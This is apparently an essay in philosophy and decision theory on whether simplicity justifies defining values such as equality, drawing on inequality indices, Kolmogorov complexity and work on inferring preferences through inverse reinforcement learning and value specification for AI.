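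It can make sense to follow a convenient rule even when it conflicts with one's judgement. Suppose the woman runs a fund and leaves the payments to clerks. One rule matches her judgements exactly but is so complicated that the clerks misapply it in 12 per cent of cases. A simpler rule disagrees with her in 5 per cent of cases, and the clerks misapply it in 2 per cent. The simpler rule leads to bad payments in at most 7 per cent of cases rather than 12, so she should use it if all bad payments are equally bad. She is still using her original judgements to decide which payments are bad. The simpler rule is a means of following those judgements more closely, and what she values for its own sake remains as complicated as before.

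### The missing exchange rate

A realist can convert both fit and simplicity into probability, as in the example with ten judgements. Zhao points out that without moral facts we have no such common measure, and so no clear way to tell how much fit to give up for a theory that is easier to use. The practical argument does not rule out that we should give up none, in which case simplicity could only break ties between theories that fit equally well.

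But people often trade one thing for another without a common unit for measuring both. Someone buying a flat may accept a longer commute for a better view, though no fact about flats determines how many extra minutes of commuting the view is worth. Atkinson's ε is an exchange rate between the incomes of rich and poor, and the judge chooses it. The woman can also choose a rate between fit and simplicity, though she can't say that someone who chooses a different rate is mistaken. So Zhao's objection shows that she doesn't have to give up any fit for simplicity, but it doesn't show that she would be wrong to do so.

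Using simplicity only to break ties is safer, but it may not leave her with one definition. Suppose her judgements rule out every ε below 0.75 or above 2, and she has no view about the values in between. Simplicity eliminates 1.37. But the index with ε = 1 uses the geometric mean, and the index with ε = 2 uses the harmonic mean, which is the number of incomes divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Neither is clearly simpler, and they give different results for the transfer in which only 40 cents of each dollar arrive.

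She also has to be careful about what counts as a tie. If she treats any two values of ε that differ by 0.1 as tied, she can move from 2 to 0 through a series of ties. The formula is simplest at 0 because the index is then zero for every distribution, which means it no longer measures inequality. She should therefore compare each candidate with her original judgements, not with the last candidate she accepted.

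### Unexplained distinctions

The moral philosopher Shelly Kagan rejects what he calls dangling distinctions, which someone treats as morally relevant although no broader distinction explains why they matter. In Kagan's example, a slaveholder wonders when a gentleman must help someone who is being whipped. He finds that a principle based on skin colour matches all his intuitions, but the match doesn't justify the principle. Kagan uses the same test against the distinction between doing harm and letting it happen.

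Zhao isn't sure what Kagan's grounds are, but suggests that one could defend the test by appeal to fairness. If I judge Tom harshly for breaking a promise to a friend, I must judge Jane just as harshly for doing the same, unless I can point to a difference between them that matters. If every distinction must be justified by a more general one, we end up with only a few basic principles. Fairness would then give an anti-realist a reason to want a simple theory.

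Zhao raises several objections to this argument. Most of us accept some dangling distinctions, such as the one between friends and strangers, even after we notice that they dangle, and we don't feel that they need a justification. Where the test conflicts with a firm judgement, such as that drowning someone is worse than letting him drown, we may well be surer of the judgement. Explanations also have to stop somewhere, as Kagan admits. He is a consequentialist, and he has no further explanation of why it matters whether an act produces the most good. If one unexplained distinction is acceptable, we need a reason to think that five are worse, and the obvious reason is a preference for simplicity, which the argument was meant to support.

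The inequality indices have the same problem. Neither the Gini nor Atkinson's index changes when two people swap incomes, so both treat like cases alike, but each contains something unexplained. The Gini gives a poorer person more weight than the next one up, even if their incomes differ by a single cent. A defender can say that a person's rank matters, but will struggle to explain why it should matter in equal steps. With ε = 1, Atkinson's index treats the doubling of any income as equally valuable, and that is no easier to explain by a more general principle. Anyone who rejects every index with an unexplained element has to reject both.

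The slaveholder's principle is still bad, but this has little to do with simplicity, since "everyone counts" and "only white people count" are about equally short. An anti-realist can reject the second because she cares about the people it leaves out, or because she doesn't want to hold a view that people adopted in order to keep slaves. Zhao leaves room for this by letting anti-realists give up judgements that rest on distinctions they don't endorse on reflection. If a woman notices that she expects a higher minimum income for people who look like her, she can drop that distinction, which makes her definition simpler. Zhao compares such repairs to straightening a street corner here and there, rather than demolishing whole neighbourhoods as Haussmann did.

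### A wish to be whole

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett defended his taste for general principles without appealing to moral facts. He called this taste a personal matter and, in a passage that Zhao quotes, traced it to a wish "to be whole and interconnected in my person", so that he could understand some of his attitudes as parts of more general ones. Zhao also cites Nietzsche, who thought the will to a system showed a lack of integrity. Most people may be closer to Nietzsche, since philosophers are known for liking systems more than others do.

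Zhao accepts that a preference like Bennett's needs no defence as a matter of taste, but objects to basing moral judgements on it. To call an act wrong is to say that other people have reason not to do it, and that we may blame them if they do. Zhao explains the objection with the philosopher David Enoch's principle that when people's preferences conflict over something that affects them all, they should look for an impartial solution. If the rest of the group wants to go to the park, I shouldn't insist on a film. Similarly, someone whose love of simplicity has made him a utilitarian shouldn't condemn people for refusing to kill one person to save five.

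Much of this doesn't apply to a woman who is only defining her own goal. If she uses Atkinson's index to decide where to send her savings, she isn't condemning anyone who prefers the Gini. Zhao also mentions Bernard Williams's view that a person has a reason to do something only if her existing motives could lead her to accept that she has one. On this view, the woman's taste for simplicity can give her a reason to choose a simple definition, even though it gives none to people who don't share that taste.

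But Enoch's principle covers decisions as well as judgements. A finance minister who sets taxes by the index she finds most elegant imposes her taste on millions of people, whether or not there are moral facts. The case of private giving is less clear. Suppose the woman thinks one family needs the money more but gives it to another because her tidier index ranks that family higher. The first family could complain that they went without because she put a formula ahead of her own judgement. If she had no view about which family needed it more, they would have no such complaint, since she had to choose somehow, although they might have preferred a coin toss.

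A defender of Bennett could reply that if there are no moral facts, her concern for equality is also only a preference, and one that many people don't share. Acting on it should then be self-assertive if acting on her wish for an elegant definition is. But the two preferences seem relevantly different. Her concern for equality is about how other people fare, while her wish for an elegant definition is about herself, and it is more reasonable to ask others to make sacrifices for the first than for the second.

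### Knowing what one stands for

Carlsmith (2023), in *Seeing more whole*, gives a fuller account of why someone might want her values to be coherent even if there are no moral facts. The essay before it, *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, considers two common answers and finds neither adequate. One is that some people just happen to prefer consistent and coherent values. The other is that such values protect us from money pumps, sequences of actions that take a person back to where she started, but with less money. For example, someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples might swap an apple for a pear, the pear for an orange and the orange for an apple. If she pays a dollar for each swap, she ends up with an apple again and three dollars less. Both answers leave open how much coherence is worth. If one of those preferences matters a great deal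 to her, losing three dollars is a weak reason to give it up.

According to Carlsmith, ethical reflection first helps people see what they can be. He imagines asking someone a question a day about a utopia. On Monday she says that the world would be better if the utopians were happier still and some barely happy lizards also existed. On Tuesday she says that a world with greater equality and a higher total and average of happiness would be better again, and that world turns out to contain only barely happy lizards. On Wednesday she says that utopia is obviously better than any number of such lizards, and on Thursday that she never prefers things in a circle. Each answer is attractive, but all four can't be true of her at once, whether or not she likes tidy theories.

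But this argument supports consistency rather than simplicity. The Gini and every Atkinson index rank distributions without cycles, and so could a carefully written list of ten thousand separate verdicts. Learning which combinations are impossible rules out some candidates but gives her no reason to prefer the shortest of those that remain.

Carlsmith's second point comes closer to a defence of simplicity. He describes friends who gave up total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of welfare, for something looser that one of them calls the "it's a big mess" view. Carlsmith sympathises, but thinks they have lost something, because a total utilitarian knows what she is promoting. Someone who follows her intuitions can say what she would do in any particular case, but not what all her choices add up to, so she is poorly placed to endorse, reject or change the result. A simple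 definition helps because she can take it in as a whole, which she can't do with ten thousand separate verdicts. With ε = 1, for example, a 10 per cent rise counts the same for everyone, rich or poor, and she can ask herself whether she wants that.

A simple definition still has to be accurate. Carlsmith's example is a man who declares that all men are created equal while owning slaves. His principle is short, but it doesn't describe him. Carlsmith warns against simplifying or distorting ourselves to make ourselves easier to see. Someone who wants to know what they stand for might therefore do best with a short definition and a list of the cases where they depart from it.

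People can also change what they care about. Carlsmith imagines someone who is eating pork when he hears about a dog whose owner keeps it in a cramped crate, beats it and plans to eat it. He is horrified, but he feels nothing when he remembers that farmers keep pigs in similar conditions. After considering other animals, he works out that his sympathy goes to whichever ones his culture treats as important. If he only wanted a definition that fitted his reactions, he could stop there and go on eating. But he can also look at the pig again and decide that what troubled him about the dog was its suffering, and that the pig's suffering matters too. Carlsmith thinks that if he stops eating for that reason, he does care about the pig, even if he still feels nothing.

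If this is right, Zhao's proposed limit on simplicity is less strict than it looked. Someone who breaks ties between definitions that fit equally well takes her present judgements as fixed, but an anti-realist is free to change them. Still, the man with the pork chop adopts the principle "suffering matters" because of what he sees in the pig, not because it may be simpler than "suffering matters in animals my culture honours". Carlsmith also cautions anti-realists against assuming that they can call a distinction arbitrary in the way a realist would. And he concedes that self-examination competes with jogging and practising public speaking, so one still has to ask how much it is worth, though he himself values it highly.

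### The shortest value one can hold

A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) proposes a more mechanical rule, which is to choose the utility function with the shortest description from among those we could bring ourselves to hold. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If each of us had a fixed one, there would be no point in arguing about values. But if we can change it, each of us has a range to choose from.

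As a model, the commenter imagines a mind with several value systems, each with its own utility function, and weights that the person can adjust:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

She then chooses the weights that make U as short as possible to describe. If she could pick any weights, this would usually mean putting all the weight on the function with the shortest description. Suppose a definition of welfare takes 200 bits, one of equality 300 and one of loyalty to friends 5,000. Unless the three have a lot in common, describing a mixture of them takes about 5,500 bits, plus some for the weights, while describing welfare alone takes 200. She would keep equality and loyalty to friends only if she couldn't bring herself to give them up, so the result depends mostly on what she already cares about.

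Suppose she can't bring herself to give any of her values a weight below a tenth. The rule now favours weights that are short to write down, such as equal ones, so the choice of units starts to matter. If one function counts years of life and another counts friendships, equal weights make a friendship worth a year of life. If she had counted months instead, a friendship would be worth a month, though nothing she cares about gives her a reason to prefer either unit.

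The rule does provide the exchange rate between simplicity and fit that Zhao found missing, but the rate is odd. Among the definitions she could accept, the rule gives fit no weight, so one she can barely accept beats one that fits perfectly if it is a single bit shorter. A difference that small can depend on the language in which she writes the definitions.

Another commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* makes the gentler suggestion that we try to reduce our morality to as few explicit values as possible, then look closely at where the short version fails to describe our real morality. The commenter finds that our real morality would often, though not always, benefit from a change. Someone who follows this suggestion decides each conflict for herself, much as in reflective equilibrium, without a rule that she must side with the shorter version.

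### Many values and simple futures

The post itself argues against any simple definition of everything we value. Yudkowsky had met many people who believed they had found the one great moral principle, or a simple utility function that would make an artificial superintelligence safe. He argues that people have many values, which don't derive from one another. A mother, for example, doesn't love her daughter as a means to some further aim. He thinks we should no more expect to compress human morality into a simple function than to compress a large computer file into ten bits, and that leaving out even one value could be disastrous. He cites Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* as an example of a future that gives people everything they want except control over their own lives.

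He also has a test for whether people really hold the principle they defend. Someone might propose complexity as the only value and add that it would lead mothers to love their daughters, since that relationship is very complex. But if he valued only complexity, he would say that a mother's love is good only because it adds complexity. His defence shows that he values the love. The test also applies to simplicity. A woman who praises the Gini for its simplicity and adds that it gets the important cases right is using her judgements about cases as the standard. If she valued only simplicity, she would have to say that those verdicts are good because they come from a short formula.

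The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments that what people aim at may differ from what is good for them. They may want many things, and happiness may still be the only thing that makes their lives go better. Yudkowsky asked why someone who rejects this shouldn't just answer "No". A realist can reply that there is a fact about what is good for people, whatever they say. The woman choosing her own aims can't appeal to such a fact, so if she finds she has many values, she can't dismiss all but one as mistakes.

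But Yudkowsky's argument is about human values taken together, and equality could have a simple definition even if the whole collection doesn't. A simple index of equality does little harm as long as the person using it keeps welfare, friendship and freedom as separate values. It becomes dangerous when she gives it to someone else as a statement of everything she wants.

*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a 2010 LessWrong post, suggests one situation in which someone would lose little by choosing a much simpler definition. It describes an imaginary alien who has all the values of a typical human, plus one that matters far more to him than the rest: he wants to fill the universe with a substance that produces pleasure. As long as he can't do this, he behaves much like a human. If he passes his values on to a superintelligence that can, the future will be very simple, even though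 his values are as complex as ours. Something similar could be true of us if most of our values are easy to satisfy and only a few always require more resources.

Suppose friendship is worth at most 100 points and takes almost no resources, while each unit of resources yields one point of pleasure. Someone with 50 units who leaves friendship out of her definition loses 100 points out of 150. With a million units, she loses 100 points out of 1,000,100, or about 0.01 per cent. The loss shrinks like this only if the values add up, as the post acknowledges. If she multiplies them, a future without friendship is worth nothing, however much pleasure it contains. The post also expresses uncertainty about which human values keep growing with resources. Simplicity is again a means here, because she measures the loss by her full set of values.

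### Elegance as one more value

A criterion for choosing between definitions is non-moral if it doesn't depend on how good their recommended outcomes are. Elegance clearly meets this condition when the woman uses it to choose between definitions she otherwise likes equally. If she wants elegance in her values for its own sake, as Bennett did, she has to weigh it against the other things she cares about. Suppose she gives away $10,000 a year, and using the more elegant index would send $500 of it to households she thinks need it less. She can decide that elegance isn't worth redirecting that money.

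A commenter on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* speaks of "meta-moral criteria" for judging what should go into one's utility function. Elegance might instead be one of these. She would use it to help determine what she values, but she wouldn't value it or ever weigh it against equality when she acts. The $500 still goes to the same households. But if she wants to have elegant values, she has some reason to take a drug that dulls her sympathy in awkward cases, because that would make her values simpler. She has no such reason if she only uses elegance to choose between definitions.

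In either case she has to say what elegance is, and there is more than one way to measure it. A contributor to *Kevin T. Kelly’s Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, a LessWrong discussion of simplicity in science, gives the example of a small language for writing whole numbers, in which 12 has a shorter expression than 11. Squares and powers of two count as simple in this language, but primes do not. The contributor concludes that choosing such a measure is itself a matter of aesthetics. So the woman may find that several precise definitions of elegance fit her sense of it and favour different indices. She can't settle the matter by choosing the most elegant definition, because she would first have to know which definition of elegance to use. A measure that counts principles, for example, might well come out best by its own standard because it has only one.

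## How far the shortest description can identify a value

Description length, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object, seems to offer a way to measure simplicity instead of judging it by taste. It is also called Kolmogorov complexity, although Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced it independently between 1964 and 1966 (Bédard, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025). A million ones in a row have a very short description, because a simple loop can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

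The language used for descriptions needs exact rules. English allows a paradox, which Bédard shows with the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". The phrase itself describes that number in 19 syllables. Programming languages avoid this paradox, but there are many of them, and the same object can have a different description length in each.

### Two languages, two rankings

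A program written in one language will run in another if we put an interpreter in front of it, which is a program that carries out instructions in the first language. If an interpreter for language M takes c bits to write in language L, then for every object x

K_L(x) ≤ K_M(x) + c

where K_L(x) is the description length of x in L. The same holds in the other direction with a different interpreter. So the two lengths never differ by more than a constant, which depends on the languages and not on x. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) presents this result, the invariance theorem, as the reason why description length makes sense even though it depends on a programming language.

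For a file of a billion bits, a constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters. But definitions of inequality are very short. In the programming language Python, for a list of incomes x, one can write the Gini index as

`sum(abs(a-b)for a in x for b in x)/2/len(x)/sum(x)`

which takes 50 characters. Atkinson's index with ε = 1 is

`1-prod(x)**(1/len(x))*len(x)/sum(x)`

which takes only 35. But Python has a built-in command for adding up a list and none for multiplying one, so a programmer must first import `prod` from a library, which brings the total to 52. The Gini is therefore shorter in Python as it stands, and Atkinson's index is shorter in a Python with one more built-in command. A clever programmer might trim either formula, but nobody's view of inequality should depend on what the designers of Python chose to build in.

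The difference becomes enormous if we treat shorter descriptions as more probable. Solomonoff proposed setting probabilities before any data arrive so that each additional bit of length roughly halves the probability of a hypothesis. At eight bits per character, a lead of 15 characters gives Atkinson's index odds of about 10³⁶ to 1. If we count the import, the Gini leads by two characters, which gives it odds of 65,536 to 1.

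A ranking is guaranteed to survive a change of language only if the difference in length between the two descriptions exceeds the combined length of the two interpreters. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to disagree by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. If each interpreter takes 300 bits, the difference must exceed 600 bits, or 75 characters, which is more than either formula contains. Someone can also design a language to favour a chosen index by reserving a one-character program for it and leaving the rest of the language almost unchanged. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine.

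In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to exclude such rigged languages on the principle that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to imitate. He imagined computers imitating one another at random and asked how often each would turn up in the long run. He proved that no stable answer exists for the set of all computers, and he thinks the reason for this suggests that every other attempt must fail too. Restricting the set can remove some of the dependence on the choice of computer, but someone has to choose the restriction.

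Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that the starting point matters less as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that the predictions of different versions converge in the long run, but that this convergence requires a method no computer can carry out exactly. Convergence is of some help to a weather forecaster, who gets new data every day, but of less help to the woman choosing between ε = 1.1 and ε = 1.2, who has no judgements about cases that could correct a bad starting point.

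### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

She may have made few judgements about distributions, but she has made thousands of choices about money, and a complete description of them would be long enough that the choice of language would matter less. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, try to infer what someone wants from her choices. They express it as a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formally introduced the problem in 2000, thought that a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a list of actions does. So one might hope that the shortest description of what people do will contain what they value.

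Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this hope fails for people who make systematic mistakes. They split a person's policy π, the rule that fixes what she does in every situation, into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what she wants, and the planner turns that into actions, with her biases and mistakes. The pair is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her for longer cannot help.

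Any reward function is compatible with any policy. To prove this for a policy π, take the planner p that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π for every R. A lifetime of generous acts is therefore compatible with a hatred of the poor, given a strange enough planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. They also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and others to show that if we know nothing about the planner, then whatever a helper does on someone's behalf, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

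A small example shows how much this leaves undecided. Suppose a woman passes a collector for a poverty charity every day. She gives a dollar when she is rested and keeps it when she is tired. People who know her would say that she wants to help but forgets to when she is tired. The intended pair matches this description. It counts giving as worth 1 and keeping as worth 0 on all days, and its planner chooses the better action only when she is rested.

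Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that produce the same behaviour. One combines an indifferent planner, which ignores the reward, with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does. The last reverses both signs in the greedy pair, so that she is punished for whatever she does and her planner seeks out the punishment. We can reverse the signs in the intended pair as well:

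| Pair | Reward when rested (give, keep) | Reward when tired (give, keep) | How the planner chooses | What a helper maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Highest reward when rested, keeps when tired | Always give |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Gives when rested, keeps when tired, whatever the reward | Anything |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest reward | Give when rested, keep when tired |
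| Greedy, signs reversed | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest reward | Keep when rested, give when tired |
| Intended, signs reversed | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Lowest reward when rested, keeps when tired | Always keep |

With two states and two actions, only four policies are possible. A helper who knew her behaviour perfectly could end up following any of them on her behalf.

### Why the wrong pairs are short

Armstrong and Mindermann show why description length does not justify dismissing the strange pairs as contrived. Applying the planner to the reward in the shortest pair compatible with her behaviour yields her policy. A few more instructions turn that policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, for instance, we write a planner that always outputs the policy and add a reward of zero. Each of the three is therefore longer than the shortest pair by at most those few instructions.

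Reversing the signs also adds little to the length of a description. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Adding two minus signs turns (p, R) into (−p, −R), and adding them again brings back the original pair. Neither pair's shortest description can therefore be much longer than the other's, even though R and −R rank outcomes in opposite order.

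Opposite rewards can each explain the same action with a sensible planner, without the seemingly absurd assumption that the planner seeks out the worst result. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, and calling makes sense under both.

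Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, since the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a similar argument for the two greedy pairs, provided the planner can read the code of the reward function. Limiting the length of the reward alone or of the planner alone doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the shortest possible reward and the greedy pairs have very short planners.

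Some of these claims are more secure than others. Armstrong and Mindermann prove, without any assumption about languages, that every reward is compatible with every policy and that the three degenerate pairs produce the right behaviour. They prove the claims about length only for languages in which the few extra instructions add at most c bits, and they treat differences of up to c bits as negligible. They call such a language c-reasonable, or simply reasonable if c feels low enough. They describe the general claims about "reasonable" languages as semi-formal and accept that someone could rig a language to express the intended pair in a single character.

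The claim that the intended pair is clearly longer than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, supported by several informal arguments. Anyone who has the intended pair can work out how biased the person is in every situation, which is a great deal of information. For example, experimenters have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influence how much they will pay for goods, and the influence is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which decisions are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Philosophers and economists have studied rationality for a very long time, but nobody has found a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour.

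The size of c matters. In a review on the conference's public page for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (NeurIPS 2018), one reviewer complained that the submitted version gave no upper limit for this constant. If c is 100 bits, a pair can count as one of the shortest even though there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many possible programs of its length as of the minimum length. The same reviewer at first found the assumption about the complexity of the intended pair unjustified, but accepted it after reading the reply.

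### Whether the intended account could be the shortest

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the conjecture. Each degenerate pair contains the policy, and the shortest description of the policy may be the intended planner applied to the intended reward. If we considered the woman with the charity in thousands of situations instead of two, "She wants to help but forgets when tired" might be the most compact way to generate all her actions. The greedy pair would have to contain this same explanation to specify which actions to reward, so it would be slightly longer.

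According to Kokotajlo, the informal arguments don't rule this out. They show that the intended pair is complex, but the policy may be just as complex. He also thinks that the same arguments would wrongly count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics. A physicist describes the world with laws and initial conditions, and these have degenerate versions too, such as an initial condition that lists everything that will ever happen. Physicists haven't finished their search either, yet most people would still trust simplicity to lead them to the right laws.

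Another of Kokotajlo's examples, close to the subject of equality, is a person who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. We can keep believing him if we add an excuse for each of these facts, or we can suppose that he wants his friends to think he cares. The second explanation is shorter, and many people would accept it for that reason. Here the shorter explanation does seem to identify the motive, though Kokotajlo offers this only as one case. He suspects that simplicity is not enough, partly because a good theory of the brain may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

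In one of his two answers, Armstrong compared the pairs to compressed files. The degenerate pair unpacks into one picture, the policy, while the intended pair unpacks into the same picture plus a second, detailed one of all the person's biases. The second file has to be larger unless there is a simple way to compute the biases from the policy. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what it should prove, because if he is right, there is such a way. Armstrong conceded that one might exist, but took the failure to find it as evidence against it.

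Armstrong's other answer was that even if the intended pair beats the three degenerate ones, it cannot clearly beat its own reversal. Kokotajlo thought this would make simplicity useless everywhere, since any theory has a twin with two changes that cancel out. A search that starts with the shortest theories would find the original before the twin. Armstrong responded that physics is different. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could finish their task of predicting the world, but someone who could predict every human action would still have to decide what people want.

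Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture remains unproved. But even if his hypothesis is true, the intended pair is only a few instructions shorter, and a change of language can reverse a difference that small. The reversed pair may be just as short as the intended one. In Python, the commands `max` and `min` are equally long, so a greedy planner that takes the highest number, where giving has 1 and keeping has 0, is the same length as one that takes the lowest, where giving has 0 and keeping has 1. We need information from outside the program to tell whether a number stands for something she wants or something she avoids.

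Armstrong notes that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs. But others almost as bad would take their place, and by the time we had excluded all of those, we would have specified the intended pair ourselves.

### What behaviour reveals when we know the planner

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming a planner. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what an unlimited amount of behaviour would then reveal. If the person always chooses the best action, we learn which action is best in each situation but little about how much better it is. Random mistakes can help. A common model, known as Boltzmann rationality, makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. With two actions, the probability of giving is

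P(give) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is the advantage of giving over keeping and β measures how reliable she is. If β is 1, someone who gives on 73 per cent of days has an advantage d of about 1, and someone who gives on 88 per cent has an advantage of about 2. The frequency of her mistakes thus shows how strongly she prefers giving. Skalse and colleagues found the same when people compare two courses of events: noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones, provided the noise has exactly this form.

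Even then some ambiguity remains. Suppose she receives a deposit whenever she enters a certain state and loses it again on leaving. The new reward function is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where an action a takes her from state s to state s′, Φ(s) is the deposit for state s, and γ is the factor by which she discounts rewards one step later. Over any sequence of states the deposits cancel, apart from the one at the start, so the two reward functions lead to the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data cannot remove this ambiguity. It does no harm as long as her circumstances stay the same, because both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

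Which account of a donor's values is right can matter a great deal when circumstances change. Suppose her dollar has an equal chance of reaching a poor family or a middle-income one, and keeping it is worth 4 to her. She may value the first result at 10 and the second at 0, or the other way round. Giving is worth 5 on average in both cases, so she gives, and we can't tell from her choice which family she wants to help. If the charity improves and now reaches the poor family 90 per cent of the time, giving is worth 9 on the first account and 1 on the second. A helper who wrongly assumed the second account would stop giving just when the charity had become better at reducing inequality.

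Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem affects all the standard planners. If the odds change even slightly, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can be as far from the true one as their measure of distance allows. The result assumes that rewards can depend on what an action leads to, which seems right for someone who cares about equality. Watching people in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that, if the environments differ enough, what we learn carries over to new ones even when the exact reward remains unknown.

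All this assumes that the observer has the right planner. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the best policy when the person makes other kinds of mistakes, but only if she takes the best action more often than any other. The woman with the charity doesn't meet this condition if she forgets to give on four tired days out of five, and the observer would conclude that she values keeping her money when tired. To recover her full ranking of policies, he can be wrong only about how noisy her choices are.

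Recent work finds further gaps when people are still learning or may hold false beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose choices improve until, on average, she does almost as well as the best policy, and finds that in general her behaviour reveals only her favourite action in each situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) asks which actions remain possible in new circumstances when both an agent's beliefs and its goals are uncertain. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that when two parties respond to each other, watching one fixed pair of strategies can be too little to recover the reward function exactly, so it aims for one that leads to approximately the right responses.

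None of these studies relies on brevity to pick out the true reward. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) accept that a set of reward functions fits the data and choose the option that does best under the worst of them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses cases where people's wants are already known to learn how people turn wants into actions, which requires someone to have identified those wants in some other way.

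### Carrying a value into a new model of the world

Even a known utility function can become unclear when its holder's picture of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an artificial agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum theory in which atoms are neither basic nor sharply defined, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

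De Blanc translates the states of the new model into states of the old one and then applies the old utility function. If U is the old function and φ maps each new state s to an old state, the utility of s is U(φ(s)). The map can also be uncertain. For example, if a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

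To find φ, de Blanc asks that each model be able to imitate the other as accurately as possible. Suppose T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ give the probabilities of moving between states after action x in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ give the probabilities of what the agent will observe. With a second map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, the method makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

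This version follows de Blanc's verbal explanation because the observation terms in the printed formula contain extra factors that don't fit the sizes of the matrices. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. In the first term, for example, we translate a new state into the old model, predict the action's effect there, translate the result back, and compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

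De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle position about equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore has utility 1 and every other position has utility 0, as most people would expect.

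But the sum doesn't include the utility function. The method preserves the agent's ability to predict, and it preserves what the agent valued only insofar as this depends on the same features. In the old corridor, the right end was also three steps from the left end. If the agent wanted to be three steps from a heater at the left end, it should now stand at the fourth position, but the method sends it to the fifth. Wanting to be at the right end and wanting to be three steps from the heater give the same utility function over the four old positions, so no method that receives only this function and the two models can determine which goal the agent had.

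A value can also depend on a difference that does not affect predictions. Suppose the old model contains two rooms that look alike and respond to every action in the same way, but the programmer gave one a utility of 1 and the other 0 because someone lives in the first. Swapping the two rooms in the map leaves the sum unchanged, so the method is as likely to protect the empty room as the inhabited one. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and does not claim that it solves the general problem. The method covers only models with a finite number of states and would take too long to compute for large ones.

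### Refining a value that is already partly understood

A person defining her own value has advantages over an observer. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes two worlds that would leave exactly the same record of someone's past, although a different action would be right in each. Any procedure that relies only on the record has at least a 50 per cent chance of error in one of them, however long the record is. Reliable statements of preference or experiments can distinguish the two worlds. The woman with the charity can say that she thinks giving is good, which rules out the reversed pair. She can also say that keeping the dollar when tired was a lapse, which rules out the greedy pair.

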